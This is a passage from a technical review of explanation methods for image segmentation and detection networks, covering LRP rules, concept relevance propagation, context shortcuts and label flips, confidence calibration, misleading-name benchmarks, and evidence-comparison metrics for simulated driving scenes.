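The shares z_ij / z_j add up to 1, so each layer has the same total relevance as the one after it. An invented example shows one step. A neuron with a relevance of 1 receives contributions of 3 from a wheel detector, 2 from a rail detector and −1 from a sky detector, which add up to 4:

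| Source | Contribution | LRP-ε | LRP-γ (γ = 0.25) | LRP-z⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 3 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Rails | 2 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Sky | −1 | −0.25 | −0.19 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

LRP-ε is the basic rule with a tiny number ε added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. It can give noisy maps when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 100 and −99 add up to 1, so their shares are 100 and −99. LRP-γ reduces this effect by giving positive contributions extra weight, and LRP-z⁺ ignores negative ones.

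All three rules keep the total relevance constant but divide it differently, so conservation alone does not make a map faithful. Some networks also need further conventions. In *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026) extended LRP to PIDNet, a fast segmentation network that they trained to mark floods in drone images. PIDNet multiplies some signals by a gate, a value between 0 and 1 that another branch computes. They assign all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. If a network used rails only to open or close a gate, the rails would receive no relevance through that gate, even if they were decisive.

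### One map per channel

An ordinary LRP map often resembles the predicted mask. For a school bus, the map from DeepLabV3+ covered the whole vehicle. Dreyer and colleagues get more detail with concept relevance propagation, which restricts the backward pass to one channel of a chosen layer. When the relevance reaches that layer, they set it to zero in every other channel and continue back to the pixels. The resulting map shows which pixels contributed to the prediction through that channel. In the invented example, restricting the LRP-ε pass to the rail detector would leave a total relevance of 0.50, located where the detector had responded to rails.

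L-CRP adapts concept relevance propagation to segmentation and object detection. It treats every channel as a concept, and a person names the concept by looking at the training images in which the channel had the most relevance, cropped to the relevant part. For a school bus, one of the two most relevant channels responded to wheels and the other to the combination of yellow and black. An auditor can learn much more from this than from a heatmap of the whole bus.

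The maps for the channels of one layer do not always add up to the full LRP map. In a U-Net, skip connections between the encoder and the decoder carry some of the relevance past the deeper layers. An auditor who examines only the bottleneck could miss a cue that the network uses from an earlier layer.

### Switching off concepts

To test whether L-CRP ranks concepts correctly, Dreyer and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on channels instead of pixels. They switched off or restored the highest-ranked channels first and measured how much the logits in the predicted mask changed. They repeated both tests in about 20 layers per network, with 100 predictions each. Higher scores are better:

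| Ranking method | Switching off, U-Net | Switching off, DeepLabV3+ | Restoring, U-Net | Restoring, DeepLabV3+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-z⁺ | 4.57 | 2.52 | 4.96 | 2.62 |
| LRP-γ | 4.90 | 2.78 | 5.54 | 2.75 |
| LRP-ε | 4.32 | 3.24 | 5.18 | 3.27 |
| Gradient | 4.81 | 3.66 | 5.65 | 3.77 |
| Highest activation | 3.03 | 2.10 | 3.72 | 2.36 |

Ranking channels by activation was clearly worst, since a channel can respond strongly to something in the image that is irrelevant to the class. The plain gradient beat every LRP rule in three of the four columns, so readability is a stronger reason than faithfulness to use LRP on segmentation networks. With LRP-γ, 22 percent of the U-Net's channels held 80 percent of the relevance, compared with 33 percent for the gradient. An auditor would still have to inspect about 110 channels in a layer of 512, which is a lot of work.

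Heydari and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the last four convolutional layers of their flood network. LRP-ε, the gradient and Grad-CAM did best, while activation was only slightly better than a random order. These tests have the same weakness as tests that cover pixels, because switching off half of a network's channels puts it in a state that never occurred during training.

### Dogs and frisbees

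Dreyer and colleagues look for context bias by computing, for each concept and class, the share of positive relevance that falls outside the object. They call this share the context score. It is near 0 when the concept describes the object itself and near 1 when it describes the surroundings.

They compared the scores with how much each concept's relevance changed when they replaced the background with noise, grey or random colours. The correlation was 0.55 for the U-Net and 0.68 for DeepLabV3+, and higher for two object detectors. This is moderate support, and it partly checks LRP against itself, because the comparison uses the change in relevance rather than in the network's output. The U-Net also performed poorly, with a mean IoU of 0.35 on Cityscapes.

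The paper's opening example of context in segmentation is a horse at a jump, where a concept for vertical bars marked the hurdle. The measured effects come from YOLOv6, a detector that draws boxes, trained on the everyday photographs of the COCO dataset. Its frisbee detections relied on concepts for dogs. When Dreyer and colleagues switched these concepts off, the frisbee logit fell by about 6 percent in images with a dog and did not change significantly in images without one. In one photograph, they removed the dog itself by inpainting, and the detector no longer found the frisbee. The average fall is small, but it can be enough to lose a detection that was already uncertain.

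The result for surfboards was similar. In the training data, 97 percent of surfboards appear with a person, but only 5 percent of people appear with a surfboard. As expected from these figures, switching off concepts for people affected surfboard detections more than switching off concepts for surfboards affected person detections. In some images, switching off 3 of the layer's 512 channels made the detector miss the surfboard.

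The two approaches can work together. In the frisbee case, concept analysis suggested dogs as a cue, and object removal then tested this by changing the actual image.

### Concepts that include their background

Another form of concept analysis starts with a concept that a person has chosen. For this concept, the auditor trains a concept embedding, the small linear classifier described in the first section. Schwalbe and colleagues found that such classifiers often learn the background of their example images as well as the concept.

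They used five image classifiers (VGG16, MobileNetV3, EfficientNet, ViT and Swin) and two object detectors (YOLOv5 and DETR), but no segmentation network. The concepts came from Pascal VOC, with 20 classes, and a subset of ImageNet with 50. They cut out the test objects, pasted them onto backgrounds of ten types, and compared the concept classifier's IoU on each type with its IoU on arbitrary backgrounds. The table shows the relative change in percent, averaged over the seven networks, for concept classifiers that they had built by averaging one classifier per training image:

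| Concept | Field | Road | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red fox | +4.8 | −2.4 | −15.8 |
| African elephant | +5.4 | −2.8 | −17.2 |
| Wild boar | +4.6 | +0.1 | −11.1 |
| Street sign | +3.7 | −5.3 | −11.3 |
| Tram | +5.5 | −0.2 | −18.1 |
| Park bench | +12.6 | −7.1 | −25.6 |

On road backgrounds, the IoU fell for 42 of the 50 ImageNet concepts, but by more than 5 percent for only 8 of them. With the Pascal VOC concepts, it fell for 11 of 20. The problem is therefore common, but usually small on roads. These IoU changes are averages over seven networks, so the drop in a single network could be larger.

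Schwalbe and colleagues suspect that the classifier for "fox" uses the field as extra evidence, since a fox should be harder to pick out against vegetation than against asphalt. A simpler explanation is that a field may just be an uncluttered background, which makes any object easy to outline. In the table, trams and street signs gain about as much from a field as foxes do, and almost every concept is hard to pick out against machinery, which is full of detail. Concept classifiers trained on varied backgrounds did better on such backgrounds, which is better evidence of a learned bias.

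Schwalbe and colleagues reduced the concept classifiers' reliance on backgrounds by pasting the training objects onto random scenes and retraining. The classifiers' IoU on new backgrounds rose, with little or no loss on the original photographs. One new background per image was enough, and testing a single late layer gave similar results to testing several. Plain photographs worked about as well as mosaics of several scenes or artificially generated backgrounds. The method takes little enough work to be a routine step before an auditor trusts a concept classifier.

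Some measurement errors are unavoidable. For example, if a network correctly finds an unlabelled chair in an indoor background, the test counts this as a mistake. Schwalbe and colleagues leave open whether the biases they found cause the networks to fail.

L-CRP does not train a classifier on example images, so it avoids this problem, but a person can still make the same mistake when naming a channel. If all the reference images show foxes in grass, the channel may respond to the foxes or to the grass, and the auditor has to check the relevance maps to see which.

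### Names and unfamiliar images

A concept name that fits one class can also be wrong for another. One YOLOv6 channel responded to the water around boats, but also to birds' feathers and the folds of blankets. An auditor who looked only at boats might name the channel "waves" and conclude that the network responds to water when it detects a bird. Neither Dreyer and colleagues nor Heydari and colleagues report whether different people would choose the same names.

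The choice of images also limits what an audit can find. Suppose a network can recognise a road by either its lane markings or the cars on it. When the markings are visible, removing the cars from the image does not change the output. When snow covers the markings, the network depends entirely on the cars. An audit that used only summer photographs would miss this dependence. Auditors therefore need images from the conditions in which the network will operate, though they cannot foresee all of these conditions.

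Heydari and colleagues describe a way to continue the audit while a network is in use. For every training prediction, they add up the relevance in each channel. They then group the resulting profiles and compare each new prediction with the nearest group. In one drone image, a YOLOv6 detector mistook a roof window for a white car. The prediction relied unusually heavily on a concept they had named "white vehicle side windows", so the method flagged it as an outlier. This is a single example from a detector, and they do not report how often the method misses errors or flags correct predictions.

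## Experiments that change an object's context or appearance

Researchers can learn more about a suspected cue by controlling it than by auditing a trained network as it is. They can set how often an object appears with particular surroundings in the training images, or edit the test images so that only one feature changes. Planted-bias experiments use this control to test explanation methods, while other experiments use it to measure the network's errors and so show what kinds of failure an explanation would have to reveal.

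### Birds on water and dogs indoors

In *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues studied label flips, in which a network outlines an object well but gives it the wrong class. They used two datasets:

- Waterbirds-Seg adapts a standard test for classifiers that shows land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water. The network labels every pixel "landbird", "waterbird" or background.
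- COCO-CD consists of ordinary photographs of a cat or a dog, indoors or outdoors. Achara and colleagues derived the setting from the areas of labelled indoor and outdoor things in each picture, and dropped unclear cases. When they checked 200 images by eye, the automatic label was right in 196 of the 198 that a person could decide.

For each dataset, they built two training sets of almost the same size. In the balanced set (correlation 0.5), each type of animal appears equally often in both settings. In the biased set (correlation 0.95), 1,167 land birds are on land and 62 are on water, and these numbers are reversed for water birds. The test sets contain equal numbers of all four combinations of animal and setting, with 642 images of each for birds and 125 of each for cats and dogs.

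Achara and colleagues describe the correlation of 0.95 as a stress test, but it seems close to normal, judging by their own counts. Before they balanced the cat and dog photographs, 71 percent of the cats were indoors and 5 percent outdoors, while 88 percent of the dogs were outdoors and 5 percent indoors. The setting was unclear in the rest. Among the clear cases, about 94 percent of the cats and 94 percent of the dogs were in their usual setting.

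### Correct, flipped and missed pixels

A pixel that truly belongs to an animal is correct if the network labels it as that animal, flipped if the network labels it as the other animal, and missed if the network labels it as background. The shares of correct, flipped and missed pixels add up to 1.

A flip lowers IoU, but so do other errors. Suppose the test images contain 100 landbird pixels and 100 waterbird pixels. If the network misses 10 of the landbird pixels, the IoU is 0.90 for landbirds and 1.00 for waterbirds. If it labels those 10 pixels as waterbird instead, the IoU is 0.90 and 0.91, because they also count as false waterbird pixels. From the two scores alone, a reader cannot tell whether the network drew poor outlines or confused the birds.

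Achara and colleagues trained U-Nets with either a convolutional encoder, ResNet-50, or a transformer encoder, MiT-B2 from SegFormer. With ResNet-50 and the usual cross-entropy loss, the share of bird pixels labeled correctly fell from 91.6 percent after balanced training to 83.4 percent after biased training. Flipped pixels rose from 5.7 to 12.6 percent and missed pixels from 2.6 to 4.0 percent, so flips account for more than four fifths of the drop.

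The 12.6 percent figure is also an average over all test images, half of which show the bird in its usual setting. If most of the flips happened in the other half, as the IoU gaps between the groups suggest, the rate there could be close to 25 percent. Some birds were only partly flipped, with one part of the body labelled "landbird" and another "waterbird". The cat and dog examples include whole animals labelled as the other species.

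### Training remedies

Besides plain cross-entropy, Achara and colleagues tried three other ways of training. One adds a Dice term to the loss, which rewards overlap. Group DRO gives more weight to whichever combination of animal and setting has the highest loss. The third is a form of CutMix that alters only the background of the training images. The table shows the percentage of animal pixels that each network flipped:

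| Encoder | Training | Birds, balanced | Birds, biased | Cats and dogs, balanced | Cats and dogs, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 5.7 | 12.6 | 8.4 | 11.6 |
| ResNet-50 | With Dice term | 5.3 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 10.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Group DRO | 5.4 | 11.7 | 7.4 | 9.9 |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix | 5.1 | 11.7 | 14.9 | 11.1 |
| MiT-B2 | Cross-entropy | 6.1 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| MiT-B2 | With Dice term | 3.6 | 10.0 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
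| MiT-B2 | Group DRO | 4.5 | 11.5 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| MiT-B2 | CutMix | 3.9 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 7.7 |

None of the remedies helped much on birds. With ResNet-50, each remedy lowered the flip rate after biased training by about one percentage point, while balanced training data more than halved it. With MiT-B2, plain cross-entropy was as good as any remedy on birds and better than all of them on cats and dogs.

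The results for cats and dogs are less clear than those for birds. Flips rose with the correlation in six of the eight settings and fell in two, while for birds they rose by 4 to 7 points in every setting. Missed pixels were also common for cats and dogs, at 7 to 15 percent, compared with 2 to 5 percent for birds. The table gives one figure per setting without error bars, and the 14.9 percent for CutMix on balanced data looks like the result of an unusually bad training run, so differences of a few points between the remedies may be chance.

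### What the network learned about the bird

To find out why the flips happen, Achara and colleagues replaced either the background or the animal in the test images with the average colour, in separate tests. They then compared the flips of the networks from biased training with those of the networks from balanced training.

The difference was largest when only the background was visible, as expected if the biased networks used the background to identify the animal. But flips also rose somewhat when only the animal was visible, most clearly for birds. A network that can usually identify a bird from the water around it may learn less about what the bird looks like. If so, removing a misleading background at test time would not fully fix the network.

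In the background-only test, the networks still located the hidden birds, with an IoU of about 0.80 or more when the type of bird is ignored. Achara and colleagues conclude that the background alone is enough to find the bird. However, the covered area has exactly the bird's outline, so the networks could have found the patch instead, and the outline may indicate the type of bird. On cats and dogs, the networks often labelled the covered animal as background, which leaves few pixels whose label could flip, so Achara and colleagues give these results little weight.

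After biased training, a simple classifier could also predict the setting from a few components of the encoder's internal features, averaged over the animal's pixels. A deep feature at the bird's position thus contains information about the surrounding water. A CAM heatmap can therefore highlight the bird even when the information came from the water.

### Medical shortcuts

Some shortcuts cause missed pixels rather than label flips. The skin photographs that Lin and colleagues studied have only two classes, lesion and background, so a lesion pixel can be missed but not mistaken for another kind of object. When padding leads the network to label the image border as background, the mask therefore has a hole, which a doctor may notice more easily than a wrong label.

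Lin and colleagues removed this shortcut by training on a randomly chosen quarter of each photograph, so that lesions also appeared at the edge. The Dice score then no longer fell with distance from the centre. They cite a survey that found that fewer than 15 percent of papers on skin lesion segmentation since 2014 used random cropping. They leave open whether transformers without padding could learn the same shortcut from their positional encodings.

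For the text and calipers on ultrasound images, they compared the network's masks before and after the clinician added the marks to a frozen picture, in recordings of 110 examinations. The table shows the Dice score between the two masks:

| Structure | Original training | Training on images without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Abdomen | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Femur | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Cervix | 0.82 | 0.97 |

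A network that ignored the marks would score 1. Training on images from which software had erased the marks moved the scores for all four structures closer to 1, and the cervix score moved the most.

These remedies worked better than those for the birds, probably because they broke the link between cue and label in the training data, whereas changing the loss leaves it in place. The link is harder to break when the cue is part of the body. Achara and colleagues cite earlier heart MRI work that traced part of a performance gap between racial groups to differences in the fat under the skin.

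### The flip-risk score

In use, there is no hand-drawn mask to reveal a flip. Achara and colleagues therefore propose a flip-risk score that needs only the network's output. At each pixel, it ignores the background probability and rescales the other two so that they add up to 1. If q_1 and q_2 are the rescaled probabilities, the risk is their entropy:

r = −(q_1 ln q_1 + q_2 ln q_2)

The score for the image is the average of r over all pixels that the network labelled as either animal.

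Suppose a pixel has probabilities of 0.10 for background, 0.54 for landbird and 0.36 for waterbird. Dividing the last two by their sum, 0.90, gives 0.60 and 0.40, and r is 0.67. The maximum of r is 0.69, when both birds are equally likely. If the probabilities are instead 0.10, 0.02 and 0.88, the rescaled values are 0.02 and 0.98, and r is 0.11. Because r is the same whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird, it cannot detect a flip in which the network gives the wrong class a high probability.

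Achara and colleagues sorted the test images by this score and divided them into ten equal groups. The lowest-risk groups had almost no flipped pixels, and the share rose sharply in the highest-risk groups. This held for both datasets, both encoders and all four training methods. Averaging over the true animal pixels instead of the predicted ones gave similar results, so the score does not depend much on an accurate outline.

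After biased training, however, noticeable flips also appeared in lower-risk groups. A reviewer who checked only the riskiest tenth of the images would therefore miss more flips here, where the check matters most. The remedies mainly reduced flips in the low and middle groups and left many in the highest. Achara and colleagues did not compare the score with a simpler one, such as the probability of the predicted class, so it is unclear how much the restriction to two classes adds.

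### Confidence on damaged images

The flip-risk score depends on the network's probabilities, which become less reliable when image quality drops. Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, measured this with the expected calibration error. To compute it, pixels are grouped by confidence, and the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy are averaged, weighted by the number of pixels. A group with an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.75 has a gap of 0.15.

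They tested U-Nets on Cityscapes images with noise, blur, extra brightness, JPEG compression or artificial fog. They also averaged the probabilities of five networks and applied temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number before the softmax. They chose this number on 50 clean images:

| Images | Dice, one network | Error, one network | Error, five networks | Error, five networks with temperature scaling |
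|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.72 | 0.063 | 0.044 | 0.011 |
| Mild damage | 0.70 | 0.070 | 0.046 | 0.039 |
| Strong damage | 0.58 | 0.153 | 0.087 | 0.062 |

Temperature scaling worked very well on clean images, but mild damage removed most of the benefit while hardly affecting the Dice score. Scaling still helped on strongly damaged images, but the error there was almost six times as high as on clean ones.

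The flip-risk score may still be useful when probabilities are poorly calibrated, because it only has to rank images. If damage made every probability too extreme to a similar degree, the ranking would change little. Studies of other uncertainty scores report mixed results on this. They use the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

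In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), combining noise, blur and low resolution reduced the Dice score from 0.764 to 0.186, while the AUROC fell only from 0.765 to 0.655. In *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026), which tested brain tumour segmentation, entropy identified failures well after a contrast change (AUROC 0.992) and fairly well with noise (0.843). When part of the image was covered, the AUROC was 0.293, so failed masks tended to have lower entropy than good ones. Unusual surroundings are also a local change, so entropy may also miss failures there, although the study measured bad outlines and not flips.

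Comparing several networks may give a better warning. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) found that a single tumour network's confidence barely changed on damaged scans, while disagreement among three networks rose by 23 percent with uneven brightness and 31 percent with blur. Comparing networks would probably help less with label flips, because networks trained on the same biased images are likely to learn the same shortcut and predict the same wrong animal.

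### Misleading names for promptable models

A promptable model takes a name as input, so an experimenter can keep the image fixed and ask for the wrong object. The benchmark by Liang and colleagues, named CAFE, has 2,146 edited images, each with a correct and a misleading name for the same object. The teddy bear in snow belongs to one of three types of edit:

- In 1,111 images, the surface changes. A suitcase has a giraffe pattern, and the misleading name is "giraffe".
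- In 593 images, only the surroundings change.
- In 442 images, the material changes but the shape stays. An aeroplane becomes a cloud, so "cloud" is correct and "real airplane" is misleading.

An image generator made 48,423 edits, and human reviewers kept 4.4 percent of them. The table shows how often each model accepted the misleading name, in percent:

| Model | Surface | Surroundings | Material | All |
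|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 10.3 | 7.9 | 66.3 | 21.2 |
| YOLO-World | 18.7 | 70.5 | 89.6 | 47.6 |
| OpenSeeD | 1.1 | 4.7 | 63.3 | 14.9 |
| OWLv2 with SAM | 7.0 | 25.5 | 62.7 | 23.6 |
| Grounded SAM 2 | 90.5 | 98.1 | 99.3 | 94.5 |
| SAM 3 directed by GPT-5.5 | 8.1 | 12.0 | 29.2 | 13.5 |

When SAM 3 accepted a misleading name, its mask nearly always covered the edited object, usually with an IoU above 0.7, so a good mask is not evidence that the name is right. OpenSeeD accepted the fewest misleading names of the models used alone, but it was also the worst at segmenting objects under their correct names, so a low acceptance rate in the table does not prove understanding.

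In the last row, the language model GPT-5.5 could call SAM 3 repeatedly, inspect the masks and reject them. The combination more than halved the errors on changed materials, but it accepted more misleading names than SAM 3 alone when the surroundings were changed.

These errors differ from the flips of the bird networks, which have to choose one label per pixel. SAM 3 processes each name separately, so it can accept both the correct and the misleading name for the same object. Liang and colleagues also used a stricter measure, counting how often a model both accepted the misleading name and rejected or misplaced the correct one. For SAM 3, this happened in 0.3 percent of the images with changed surroundings, 1.9 percent with changed surfaces and 37.8 percent with changed materials.

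The high figures for materials partly reflect language, because a model has to take account of the word "real" to reject "real airplane" for a cloud shaped like an aeroplane. The published results also cover only the edited images. They do not include how often SAM 3 accepts "polar bear" for the same teddy bear in its original setting, so we cannot tell how many of the errors the snow caused.

SAM 3 also gets names wrong in unedited photographs. In *TAG*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) show a cushion that SAM 3 outlined with an IoU of 93.2 percent but labelled "pillow". On ADE20K, keeping the model's masks but replacing its class names with the true ones raised the mean IoU by 47.2 percentage points. Giving the model perfect outlines while keeping its own class scores produced a worse result there than using its own masks.

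The experiment shows that a current model, like the older bird networks, can have much more trouble naming an object than outlining it. It doesn't show that context caused the errors. A large gain is also unsurprising, because supplying the right names removes half of the task, and many people would accept "pillow" for a cushion.

### Explaining one class against another

A label flip can mislead someone who reads an ordinary heatmap. Suppose a network labels a landbird on a lake "waterbird". In this invented example, the evidence adds up as follows:

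| Evidence | Landbird logit | Waterbird logit | Waterbird minus landbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body of the bird | 5.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Water | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Total | 5.2 | 6.0 | 0.8 |

A faithful map for "waterbird" gives the body three quarters of the credit, but mostly for evidence that a bird is present, which both classes share. The map can therefore wrongly suggest that the network relied on the bird to choose between the classes. The last column shows that the body slightly favoured "landbird" and the water reversed the decision, so the network chose the wrong class.

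The evaluator should therefore explain the difference between the two region scores, s_waterbird − s_landbird. Any method that explains a single score can do this. With gradients, the subtraction must come before any step that takes absolute values or sets negative values to zero, since the sign shows which class a pixel supports. If the correct class is unknown, the class with the second-highest score is a reasonable comparison. For missed pixels, the evaluator should compare against background.

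*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) had already adapted Grad-CAM to the question "Why P, rather than Q?" for image classifiers. Explaining the softmax probability instead of the logit is simpler, and *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) confirms that this gives a weighted contrast with the other classes. In segmentation, though, those classes include background, so part of the map would still show why the object is a bird rather than background.

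*Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) measures how concepts inside a ResNet-50 classifier affect the difference between two classes' scores. One concept was useful for recognising beagles in general but favoured the English foxhound in a comparison of the two breeds. Other concepts raised both scores, so their effects largely cancelled out. Over 202 pairs of classes, removing the concepts the method ranked highest changed the difference between the two scores more than removing random concepts did.

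All three studies used classifiers, and Achara and colleagues ran no explanation method on their networks. Their bird data would suit a test of explanation methods, because the researcher can swap the background and see whether the label changes. The choice of method would matter, since a contrastive CAM map from a deep layer could still highlight the bird. Covering the water and measuring how much the difference between the two scores changes would avoid this problem, although the covered image would again be unfamiliar to the network.

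## Comparing the evidence used in real and simulated scenes

Car makers test driving software largely in simulation, because rare and dangerous situations are hard to stage on a road. Simulated images are a distribution shift for a network trained on camera images, mainly a covariate shift in textures and light. One way to check a simulator is to run the network on a real scene and a simulated copy, and compare the outputs.

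Matching outputs can come from different evidence, as with the two tram networks in the first section. A network might identify the drivable area from the kerb in a photograph but from the unnaturally smooth asphalt in the simulated copy. It could then pass a simulated test with a missing kerb and fail the same test on a real street. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) look for such cases by explaining both outputs and measuring how far the explanations differ.

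### Decisive maps

Their explanation is a decisive map. It shows which pixels an optimiser changes, and by how much, to move the network's output by a set amount:

1. They reduce the output to a single number, s. For a steering network, s is the predicted steering value. For a segmentation network, it is the mean probability of the foreground class over the whole image, which is a region score with R set to all output pixels.
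2. They set a target s* that differs by 0.1 from the value of s for the original image x.
3. Starting from x, an optimiser alters the pixels to find an image x′ that minimises

 (s(x′) − s*)² + w · mean|x′ − x| + λ · TV(x′)

The first term pulls the output towards the target, and the second penalises large changes to the image. The third discourages speckle by penalising total variation (TV), the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Among the versions that achieved at least 80 percent of the intended change in s, the method keeps the one closest to x. If there is none, it keeps the one that moved s furthest. The map A is the absolute difference between the chosen image and x, averaged over the three colour channels.

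The optimiser runs for 80 steps on the steering network and 60 on a segmentation network, which takes about a second per map on one graphics card. The altered image stays much closer to the training data than the images in an occlusion test because it contains no grey patches.

But the map shows which changes affect the output for a small penalty, and these may not fully match the evidence the network uses. If the network can use either the kerb or the lane markings, the optimiser will alter whichever gives the larger effect for the same penalty. The formula also does not require x′ to be a plausible street, so a faint pattern in the sky counts as decisive if it changes the output.

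The choice of s causes a further problem for lane lines. They fill a small part of a street image, so their mean probability is probably already below 0.1. If so, it cannot fall by 0.1, and the optimiser has to raise it instead. The map then shows where small changes most easily produce additional lane lines, which may differ from the evidence for the lines the network had already found.

The search does not always reach its target either. In *C-DFF*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) checked 50 searches per network with a very similar method. The median final distance from the target was below 0.01 for the two segmentation outputs but 0.40 for the steering network, although they had set a tolerance of 0.08.

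### DFF and C-DFF

To compare a real image with its simulated copy, the researchers average each map down to 16 × 16 cells. Decisive-feature fidelity (DFF) is the mean squared difference between the two maps:

DFF = (1/256) Σ (A_sim(p) − A_real(p))², summed over all cells p

Despite the name, a low value means a close match.

The second distance, C-DFF, compares concepts instead of cells. A separate segmentation network, Mask2Former, assigns each cell to one of the 19 Cityscapes classes, such as road, sky or pole. The importance c_k of class k is the average of A over the cells with that label, or zero if there are none. Then

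C-DFF = (1/19) Σ (c_k,sim − c_k,real)², summed over all classes k

An invented example has four cells and two concepts:

| Cell | Concept | Real | Simulation A | Simulation B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | Sky | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Upper right | Sky | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Lower left | Road | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Lower right | Road | 2 | 6 | 1 |

In simulation A, the heat moves from one side of the road to the other. DFF is (0 + 0 + 16 + 16)/4 = 8. The average is still 1 for sky and 4 for road, so C-DFF is 0. In simulation B, the heat moves from the road to the sky. DFF is (9 + 9 + 25 + 1)/4 = 11. The sky average rises by 3 and the road average falls by 3, so C-DFF is (9 + 9)/2 = 9. A developer can use these signed changes to decide what to work on, in this case the rendering of the sky.

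DFF also rises when the heat becomes stronger without moving. If every value in the real map doubled, DFF would be 10.5, almost as high as for simulation B. In the 2026 benchmark, the distances came mostly from changes in strength for drivable area and from changes in location for steering and lane lines.

C-DFF gives a rider who fills one cell as much weight as a road that fills a hundred, so its values for small objects are noisy. The distance also depends on Mask2Former working equally well on real and simulated images. *C-DFF* replaced Mask2Former's labels on the simulated images with the simulator's own, which changed the average distance for lane lines modestly, from 2.28 to 2.52 (in units of 10⁻⁵). The researchers could not repeat this on the real images, which have no such labels.

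### Ten generators and three networks

The real images come from KITTI, a collection of recordings from a moving car. Virtual KITTI 2 contains computer-made copies of some of these drives, with the virtual camera following the same path frame by frame. Of 2,126 matched pairs, 950 had identical dimensions, and Safaei and colleagues sampled 96 of these from three drives.

Ten diffusion models generated the simulated images used in the comparison. All of them learned to recreate pictures from Virtual KITTI using colour-coded maps of the objects in each scene. The baseline model was trained only on this task. The other nine were also trained to match a network's output, decisive map or concept summary for the real image, with one model for each combination of goal and network.

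The steering network is small and convolutional. The two segmentation networks are branches of YOLOP, a convolutional network published in 2022. One branch marks the drivable area and the other marks lane lines. They share an encoder, so they are not independent examples, and the study includes no transformers. With 96 scenes, ten generators and three networks, the study has 2,880 comparisons.

In most of these comparisons, the outputs did not agree well. The average IoU between the drivable areas in the real and generated images was 0.45. For lane lines, the average agreement was 0.12 on a combined score from 0 to 1. The three generators trained to suit the steering network also produced images that hardly resembled the Virtual KITTI originals. The benchmark therefore covers few cases where the network's output is the same on both images, which is the situation that motivated it.

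### Output agreement and map distance

If similar outputs came from similar evidence, high output agreement would go with a low DFF, and the correlation between them would be clearly negative. Safaei and colleagues measured it on the 96 pairs and on 60 further pairs from two drives that the generators had not seen in training:

| Network | Main benchmark | Held-out drives |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | +0.22 | −0.07 |
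| Drivable area | −0.14 | −0.05 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.02 |

On the held-out drives, none of the correlations differed reliably from zero. In the main benchmark, the steering correlation had the wrong sign. Excluding the three failed generators did not produce a stronger correlation for the segmentation networks. DFF was also only weakly related to a learned measure of visual similarity and to the distance between the networks' internal features.

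Safaei and colleagues conclude that output agreement does not determine whether the evidence agrees. That is a fair reading, but the correlation would also be near zero if DFF measured nothing useful. Random error in the search is not the main reason for the low correlation. When they restarted the search five times from slightly different images, on only six frames, the maps had average rank correlations of 0.82 for steering and above 0.9 for the two segmentation networks. For lane lines, another possible reason is that agreement was low throughout the benchmark, and a correlation is hard to detect when one of the two quantities hardly varies.

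They also found that 426 of the 2,880 cases (14.8 percent) combine high apparent fidelity with a large difference in evidence. They identified these cases by ranking all images twice, first by a combination of output agreement and visual similarity to the Virtual KITTI picture, and then by the worse of each image's DFF and C-DFF ranks.

A rule based on ranks will always find some such cases. To see how many would occur by chance, Safaei and colleagues shuffled the evidence ranks at random. On average, the rule picked out 13.5 percent, or about 389 cases, and 95 percent of the shuffles gave between 12.6 and 14.3 percent. The real count of 426 is only about 37 higher. They report this excess as statistically significant, but it is too small to matter much in practice. The 426 cases are also not an estimate of how often a network is right for the wrong reason.

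Safaei and colleagues illustrate "high apparent fidelity" with a lane-line example whose output agreement is 0.20, which is high only compared with the average of 0.12. The drivable-area example has an agreement of 0.83, so it does show similar masks with different decisive maps.

Shuffling changed the count very little, which is a stronger result for the method. If DFF only repeated what the outputs and pictures already show, the rule would have found almost no cases. Finding out whether the additional information is about the evidence the model used requires a test with a known answer.

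### A planted cue

Safaei and colleagues built such a test for the steering network, following the same logic as the planted-bias experiments. They added a small patch to the top left of each image, covering 4.9 percent of the frame, and made two copies of the network:

- For the first copy, the brightness of the patch encoded the correct steering value during training, while the road was uninformative. This copy learned to steer by the patch, and its output had a correlation of 0.99 with the value in the patch.
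- For the second copy, the patch was present but uninformative, so the copy had to keep using the road.

They then set the patch in 60 new frames to encode the original network's prediction. Both copies now agreed equally well with the original, with a score of 0.66, so their outputs could not show which one used the patch, but the decisive maps could. The first copy's map had 3.5 times as much heat on the patch as an even spread would give, compared with 0.7 times for the second copy and 0.9 times for the original. DFF was 2.1 times as high between the original and the first copy as between the original and the second.

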